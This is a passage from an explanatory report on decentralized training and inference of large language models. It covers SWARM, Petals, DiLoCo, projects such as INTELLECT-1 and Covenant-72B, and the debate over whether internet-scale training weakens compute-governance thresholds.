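A stage that loses many peers slows down the whole run. To prevent this, peers regularly compare the queues at all stages. One peer then moves from the least busy stage to the busiest and downloads that stage's parameters. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using a 32-hour record of cloud machines joining and leaving. With a move every five minutes, throughput averaged 95.8% of the best possible, compared with 82.7% without moves. In the last hour, the figures were 88.9% and 45.4%.

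They also compared SWARM with GPipe, a standard pipeline method, and with offloading, which keeps the model in ordinary memory and loads it into each GPU piece by piece. The table shows how many minutes 16 V100s took to process 6,250 sequences with about 100 ms of added latency.

| Model | SWARM | GPipe | Offloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-3-sized layers | 186.7 | 218.4 | 272.7 |
| Four layers of width 4,096 | 48.2 | 108.8 | 33.8 |
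| 48 layers of width 4,096 with shared parameters | 452.9 | 602.1 | 372.0 |

With the added latency, SWARM was the fastest only on the model with GPT-3-sized layers. Offloading was the fastest on the other two models, including the one that Ryabinin and colleagues chose for their largest experiment. Without the added latency, GPipe was slightly faster than SWARM on all three models.

### Four weeks on 400 cheap GPUs

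In that experiment, they trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 preemptible T4 GPUs. The model had three stages of 16 layers each, and all the layers in a stage shared the same parameters, so it had only 1.01 billion parameters. Each example still took as much computation as it would in an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. The run shows that SWARM can handle that much computation, but not that it can store and average 13 billion parameters.

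Ryabinin and colleagues also trained the same model on 128 A100s, which are much faster data-center GPUs, using data parallelism and offloading. They compared only the learning curves, which were similar. The similarity suggests that SWARM doesn't impair learning, but it doesn't show that 400 T4s can match 128 A100s in speed or cost.

A separate test measured throughput in samples per second. The "possible" figures are estimates for a perfect network.

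| GPUs | Shared layers: actual | Shared layers: possible | Ordinary layers: actual | Ordinary layers: possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 T4s | 17.6 | 19.2 | 8.8 | 19.3 |
| 56 A100s | 16.9 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 25.1 |
| Both together | 27.3 | – | 13.4 | – |

The T4s reached 92% of their possible speed with shared layers but only 46% with ordinary layers, which makes it hard to accept Ryabinin and colleagues' conclusion that performance is high regardless of the architecture. They don't explain the drop, but one possible cause is that each stage has up to 16 times as many gradients to average without sharing.

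The network requirements are also higher than the paper's abstract suggests with its figure of less than 200 Mbit/s. Keeping a T4 at the middle stage fully busy took 318 Mbit/s up and 398 Mbit/s down, plus roughly 100 Mbit/s for averaging and other tasks. That is several times the 100 Mbit/s that Ryabinin and Gusev assumed for volunteers.

A smaller test compared the costs of training ALBERT-large. Ordinary training on eight guaranteed V100s took 175 hours and cost $1,374. SWARM reached the same loss on 32 preemptible T4s in 141 hours for $498, and on eight preemptible V100s in 193 hours for $1,037, so much of the saving came from the cheaper type of GPU. ALBERT-large fits easily on one T4, so a data-parallel method might have saved as much.

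In *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan and colleagues (2022) studied an easier version of this problem, in which the organisers know every machine and connection in advance. They calculated which machine should do which part of the work. In a simulated network of eight cities on three continents, their method was 4.8 times as fast as Megatron, a system designed for clusters. Ryabinin and colleagues object that such central planning is difficult when peers can join at any moment.

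Varuna, a 2022 system from Microsoft Research, trains models on preemptible cloud machines with ordinary network connections and rearranges its pipeline when machines become unavailable. Its developers used it for a model with 200 billion parameters, far more than in the SWARM experiment, but they ran it on one provider's cloud rather than on volunteers' computers.

### Storing and sending numbers with fewer bits

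SWARM and its successor Petals rely on quantization methods by their co-author Tim Dettmers, then at the University of Washington. His open-source library bitsandbytes implements them.

SWARM compresses activations and gradients to 8-bit numbers before sending them. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so if one number in a list is far larger than the rest, a scale wide enough to include it leaves few distinct values for the others. SWARM uses blockwise quantization, which divides the list into blocks and gives each block its own scale. An outlier then reduces the precision of only its own block. In a test on Wikipedia text, the model's final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.13 with compression and 21.02 without.

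Petals also compresses the stored parameters. Its 8-bit method stores the outliers, about 0.1% of the values, at 16 bits and the rest at 8. With this method, BLOOM generated text about 5% more slowly than at 16 bits and averaged about the same on three standard tests (70.3% versus 70.1%). A newer 4-bit format, NormalFloat, has 16 possible values, spaced most closely near zero, where most parameters lie. It shrinks Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, from 140 GB to about 35 GB, which fits on three T4s with 16 GB each.

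### Running finished models with Petals

Petals lets people use large models that someone else has already trained. In *PETALS*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) built it on Hivemind for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM takes up 352 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so storing it would take 44 GPUs with 8 GB each, or 22 at 8 bits per parameter.

Volunteers run servers, each of which holds some consecutive blocks (layers) of the model. A user runs a client, which needs no GPU for simple text generation. The client turns the latest token, a word or part of a word, into a vector and sends it through a chain of servers that together hold all the blocks. The client picks the next token from the result and repeats the process. Every token must pass through the whole chain before the next one can start.

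The messages are small. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), the example is a model as wide as GPT-3, whose activation for one token has 12,288 numbers, or 24 KiB at 16 bits. At 100 Mbit/s, sending it takes

24 × 1,024 × 8 / 100,000,000 seconds ≈ 2 milliseconds.

A message between continents takes around 50 milliseconds to arrive, so latency matters far more than bandwidth. Clients therefore look for the chain of servers with the lowest total computing time and latency.

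Failures are harder to handle when generating text than in training because each server caches intermediate values, called attention keys and values, for every earlier token, and these are lost if the server goes offline. The client therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each part of the chain. When a server fails, the client finds a replacement and sends it the past inputs for that part. The new server uses them to rebuild the lost values, so the other servers don't have to repeat any work.

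Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one computer. The table gives steps per second for a text of 1,024 tokens, where one step produces one token. The failure rate applies to each message between stages.

| Failure rate | Restart from the beginning | Keep no cache | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.01% | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
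| 1% | not finished in an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Each server also chooses its own blocks. A new server takes the stretch of the model with the lowest throughput, and existing servers switch blocks if this would speed up the whole network by at least 20%. In a simulation with 206 servers that came and went, throughput mostly stayed within 10–15% of the best possible. When servers picked their blocks at random, the network usually couldn't form a complete chain.

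### Petals compared with offloading

A person with one GPU could run the same models by offloading, but would have to reload every layer for each token. Even on the best hardware, moving BLOOM's 176 GB of 8-bit parameters into the GPU takes 5.5 seconds, which limits generation to 0.18 steps per second. Borzunov and colleagues measured the following speeds when generating a single short text.

| Model and servers | Network | Petals (steps per second) | Offloading (steps per second) |
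|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, three T4s | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 | 0.139 |
| Llama 2, three T4s | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 | 0.139 |
| BLOOM, three A100s | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 | 0.0495 |
| BLOOM, 14 servers in Europe and North America | real internet | 0.83 | 0.18 at best |

Petals used several GPUs in this comparison and offloading used only one, but Petals was also faster with one GPU per user. When three people shared the three T4s on the fast network, each got 2.02 steps per second, over 14 times the speed of offloading.

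The advantage largely disappears when users process many texts at once, because offloading can then load a layer once and apply it to the whole batch. With 64 sequences of 128 tokens, Petals ran Llama 2 at 155 tokens per second on the fast network and 129 on the slow one, while offloading reached 140. On the 14 real servers, BLOOM ran at 179 tokens per second, barely above the theoretical limit of 170 for offloading. When ten people shared ten gaming GPUs over 100 Mbit/s connections, each got 28 tokens per second even with low latency, compared with the 109 each could have had by offloading alone.

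Offloading has since become faster for single texts too. In SpecExec, a 2024 method that Ryabinin co-developed, a small model predicts many likely continuations and the large model checks them all in one pass, so loading the layers once can produce several tokens. Its developers reported 4–6 tokens per second on consumer GPUs for 4-bit models with more than 50 billion parameters. This is faster than the Petals speeds above, but the hardware was different.

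### What users can change and what servers can see

Petals is for using existing models and adapting them to a user's task, not for training new ones. Updating all of BLOOM's parameters with Adam would require almost 3 TB of GPU memory, so the servers' parameters never change. Instead, the client trains a small addition, such as a few vectors placed before the text or small matrices added to the layers, and stores it on the user's machine. The servers run the data forward and send gradients back, so many people can train different additions on the same servers at once.

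At the speeds Borzunov and colleagues measured with three A100s, training 16 such vectors took about 4.4 hours per million tokens.

A server that holds the first blocks can reconstruct a user's text from the activations it receives, so Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up a private network. A server can also return wrong results. To detect this, they propose sending test requests that look like ordinary ones, or running the same data through separate chains of servers and comparing the outputs. Test requests would take time to expose such a server, and running the data through several chains multiplies the work.

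### The public network

The public Petals network, or swarm, depends on volunteers, but users don't have to contribute a GPU. The software developer Simon Willison reported in *Petals* in January 2023 that it worked when he tried it. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, the project page still directed users to the swarm in April 2025 and offered models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. However, the code had last been changed in September 2024.

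In *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, Hakim and Hasan (2025) wanted to test a new way of choosing servers but could not, because the public swarm does not accept modified code. They don't give the date of their attempt, so it is uncertain whether the swarm still runs in late 2026.

Other projects have taken up the idea. Mesh LLM, an open-source program, lets users join a public network or start a private one. *OpenTela* (2026) describes a system for serving models on GPUs owned by different institutions. The system is aimed at governments and organisations that want more control over the AI they use. *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) addresses the privacy problem with a peer-to-peer network designed to protect users' data.

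## Later training networks and the argument over compute governance

In a standard Hivemind run, peers make up for slow connections by processing a very large batch before each exchange. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) instead lets each computer take hundreds of ordinary training steps on its own between exchanges. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the method to train one model on several separate clusters of chips, but groups training over the internet soon adopted it too.

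### DiLoCo's two loops

In the inner loop, every worker (a single machine or a whole cluster) starts from the same parameters θ. It trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, using AdamW, a variant of Adam. In the outer loop, the k workers measure how far their copies θ<sub>i</sub> have moved from the starting point and average the differences:

Δ = ( (θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ<sub>k</sub>) ) / k.

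They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and pass it to a second optimizer, which updates the shared parameters. The next round starts from these updated parameters.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and two workers move it to 8 and 9. The differences, 2 and 1, average 1.5. Subtracting this from 10 gives 8.5, the plain average of the two copies. Federated learning normally uses plain averaging, and so does Hivemind's least synchronized mode. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. Plain averaging performed poorly in Douillard and colleagues' tests.

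The workers exchange data only once every H steps. In the earlier billion-parameter example, averaging alone took nearly a year over 100,000 steps. With H = 500, the workers make 200 exchanges, which take about 17 hours in total.

Unlike Hivemind's default mode, DiLoCo is not equivalent to training on one large computer, because its copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Only experiments can show whether the merged model is as good.

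In their main 2023 experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter language model normally for 24,000 steps, then continued training it in several different ways for another 64,000.

| Method for the last 64,000 steps | Exchanges | Time | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers sharing a batch eight times as large | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
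| Eight workers with DiLoCo | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker taking eight times as many steps | 0 | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than large-batch training with the same amount of computation, but the researchers tuned only DiLoCo's outer optimizer, which may have put large-batch training at a disadvantage. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. Their largest model had 400 million parameters.

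*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) extended the evidence to larger models. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the researchers correctly predicted that DiLoCo would outperform data parallelism at 4 and 10 billion parameters while using less than a hundredth of the communication.

Adding workers still makes training less efficient. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI calculates from the same experiments that going from one worker to eight does as much harm as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers (about 8<sup>4.4</sup>) would need roughly 1.5<sup>4.4</sup>, or six, times as much computation as a centralized one. Nobody has tested this pattern with anywhere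 near that many workers.

Later versions of DiLoCo reduced the time workers spend waiting. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), workers exchange one part of the model at a time and keep computing meanwhile, so the traffic no longer comes in bursts. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), fast workers also no longer wait for slow ones. After a short grace period, a central program merges the updates from whichever workers have reported, giving more weight to workers that have processed more text.

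In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups kept the system doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop failed machines. In actual training, the method matched data parallelism's test scores for models of up to 9 billion parameters. It relies on a central program, which suits a company that owns all the machines better than a network of strangers.

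### Which projects use Hivemind

In 2024, the American startup Prime Intellect used Hivemind to build OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo. Later that year, it wrote its own framework, PRIME, to train a larger model called INTELLECT-1. PRIME also divides each copy of the model among the GPUs inside a server.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, its machines alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and seven minutes of synchronizing, so they computed about 84% of the time. Epoch AI rates the model about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of computation. INTELLECT-1 was therefore weak for its size, but not clearly weak for the amount of computation used to train it.

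RL Swarm, a project of the startup Gensyn, uses Hivemind to let its peers communicate. It trains models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training raises the probability of the more successful attempts. This suits slow connections because peers can generate attempts separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

Prime Intellect used the same division of labour for INTELLECT-2, with its own software. More than 800 nodes generated attempts for an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and this took four times as much computing power as updating the parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but adds that the cause may be a more general problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3,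 centrally.

Other networks share Hivemind's ideas more than its software. Pluralis Research gives each machine some of the model's layers, as SWARM does, and compresses activations up to a hundredfold. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. Nous Research reduces traffic by sending large updates first and accumulating small ones until they are large enough to send. Templar, which Covenant AI developed on the Bittensor blockchain, combines DiLoCo's local steps with compression of this kind and produced Covenant-72B. Hugging Face points out in a slide presentation that projects can combine data parallelism, model splitting and compression, because each addresses a different part of the problem.

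### Paying participants in tokens

The volunteers who trained sahajBERT wanted a good Bengali model. A project that needs data-center GPUs for months can't count on that kind of motivation, so Templar and similar networks pay participants in cryptocurrency tokens. This gives anyone with suitable hardware a reason to join, whether or not they care about the model.

Payment also attracts people who want the reward without doing the work. Bitcoin can easily detect this, because finding a valid answer takes a huge number of attempts but checking it takes a single calculation. Training has no equally quick check. A validator can repeat a participant's calculation, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, or test the result, as in Templar, where validators apply the participant's update to the model and measure how much the error falls. Templar's method rewards useful updates without requiring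 different GPUs to produce exactly matching results, but the computing power validators use doesn't directly advance the training.

Tokens also tie a network's computing power to a market price, since participants may leave if the price falls. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research and $43 million for Gensyn. These companies and their investors have a financial interest in optimistic forecasts.

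### Training across a few large data centers

News reports often use "decentralized training" to mean a single company training one model in several of its own data centers. Kryś and colleagues call this *distributed* training and reserve *decentralised* for runs on computers that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. By their definition, most of the internet projects above are only partly decentralized, since a company organizes them.

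OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across multiple sites, and Google has done the same with Gemini 1.5, but neither has published how far apart the sites were. Developers do this mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometers, but Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that, by November 2026, power and cooling limits were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers.

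*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. That is still more than eight times the 100 Mbit/s that Ryabinin and Gusev assumed for volunteers.

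### How far internet training is from the frontier

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations. For SWARM's four-week run, the hardware sets an upper limit. A T4 can perform at most 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 400 of them running for 28 days could perform no more than

400 × 65 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 28 × 86,400 ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>

operations. The true number was lower, because GPUs rarely reach their peak speed.

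*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the largest published run using a DiLoCo-type method was Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The table compares these runs with two legal thresholds. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations to carry out safety evaluations and adversarial tests. California's SB 53 requires developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish safety information and report incidents. A US executive order with a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations lapsed in January 2025.

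| Run or threshold | Operations | Relative to the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SWARM, upper limit | 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.8% |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | 100% |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 210% |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,000% |

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the training of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculated that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

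Epoch AI concludes that internet training could grow 30 to 3,000 times but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. It sees gathering enough machines as a bigger difficulty than bandwidth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached a speed that would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, though Kryś and colleagues caution that the numbers don't transfer directly because simulating proteins is a very different kind of work. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount of money would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier training run.

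Covenant-72B, the most recent run, has more parameters than any of the models Epoch AI considered. But it used slightly less computation than the largest of those runs, which took 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so it doesn't suggest a faster pace.

### Whether compute rules still work

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers that developers use to train it. Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for it, which *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) restates. Governments can detect computing power because large data centers are hard to hide. They can also count it and deny it to particular users, and a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and conceal.

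Decentralized training threatens the first of these properties most directly. When Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, Import AI (2024) pointed out that much of AI policy assumes that frontier models will come from centralized computing. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* presents such training as a further problem for compute thresholds. Its author already thought the thresholds would probably be useful only for starting a conversation between government and the largest laboratories. *BlockTrain* proposes a protocol meant to let networks of smaller actors train capable models.

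*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade. It also reports Mueller's more radical objection that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

Kryś and colleagues' analysis offers a reply to Mueller. Low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips, but they don't reduce the number of chips needed. They may even increase it, since Epoch AI's calculation suggests that training with many workers is less efficient. A government that can't find a data center may still be able to restrict the sale of advanced chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. This argument is weaker for consumer GPUs, because millions of people already own them.

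The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international agreement to restrict AI training, draws a similar conclusion from Rahman's simulations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers could exceed every existing threshold with hardware spread over sites too small for proposed monitoring rules to cover. For the highest threshold, the hardware would cost just under $4 billion. MIRI considers this unattractive but not prohibitive, and recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware. Its conclusion is a projection from published experiments, and no published training run over the internet has used even a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU rules.

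Another concern is whether anyone could stop such a run. Kryś and colleagues point out that a true peer-to-peer network might have no obvious operator for a government to hold responsible. The same would apply to running a finished model on a network like Petals. But as of mid-2025, no training network was fully decentralized. The runs described here all had named organisers, who chose the model, published the software and in many cases approved the participants. A government could regulate those organisers even if it could not inspect every machine.

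### The case that the gap protects the rules

Transformer's March 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare yet* takes the more relaxed position, and Epoch AI's estimates support it. As long as only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, and they do it in large data centers, governments can find them. Spreading a run over several such sites makes little difference, because each is still enormous.

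Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can adopt any improvement in decentralized training themselves. DiLoCo fits this argument, since Google DeepMind created it and Google has continued to develop it for its own data centers. The companies also keep other advantages, such as money for the fast memory that makes up almost half the cost of the best chips.

Internet training runs could still reach fixed legal thresholds long before they catch up with frontier models. The EU's threshold is only about 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. At the 20-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, an internet run would reach that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and California's in less than two years, though slower growth would delay both. Epoch AI concludes that internet training limits how small a model regulators can effectively cover, at least where enforcement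 depends on finding large data centers.

How much this matters depends on the rules' purpose. If they target only the most capable models of the day, regulators could keep the gap by raising the thresholds as the frontier advances. If a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, raising the thresholds would leave that level unregulated just as more people became able to reach it. Better algorithms make the second case harder because they reduce the computation a given capability requires.

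### Wide access as a benefit

Many of the people building these networks do so to remove central control. Gensyn's *GPT home why the future of training is decentralized* argues that frontier training has become too expensive for all but the largest companies, and that cheaper access would let researchers share their work openly again. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* maintains that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents training with volunteers. Both companies sell such systems or plan to profit from them.

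The crypto investor Jake Brukhman goes further in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), describing decentralized networks as a third competitor alongside the United States and China that already trains "frontier-scale models". The networks' growth rates give some support to the claim that they are gaining ground, but calling their models frontier-scale is wrong, because they are trained with hundreds of times less computation than frontier models.

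Kryś and colleagues make this argument more carefully and take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. Collectively owned models could keep a few companies or countries from gaining too much economic and political power. Such models would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' parameters stopped doing so. Until then, anyone can download models far stronger than INTELLECT-1 without training anything, which weakens both the case for the networks as a source of access and the case that they add much danger. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest judging the networks by their *marginal* risk, meaning the risk they add to what is already available. They think government intervention may be unnecessary if the networks stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

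They also hope that decentralized training could use private data, such as conversations or car sensor readings, without its owners having to hand it over. This would be hard to combine with open participation, because checks like those in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol don't work on private data.
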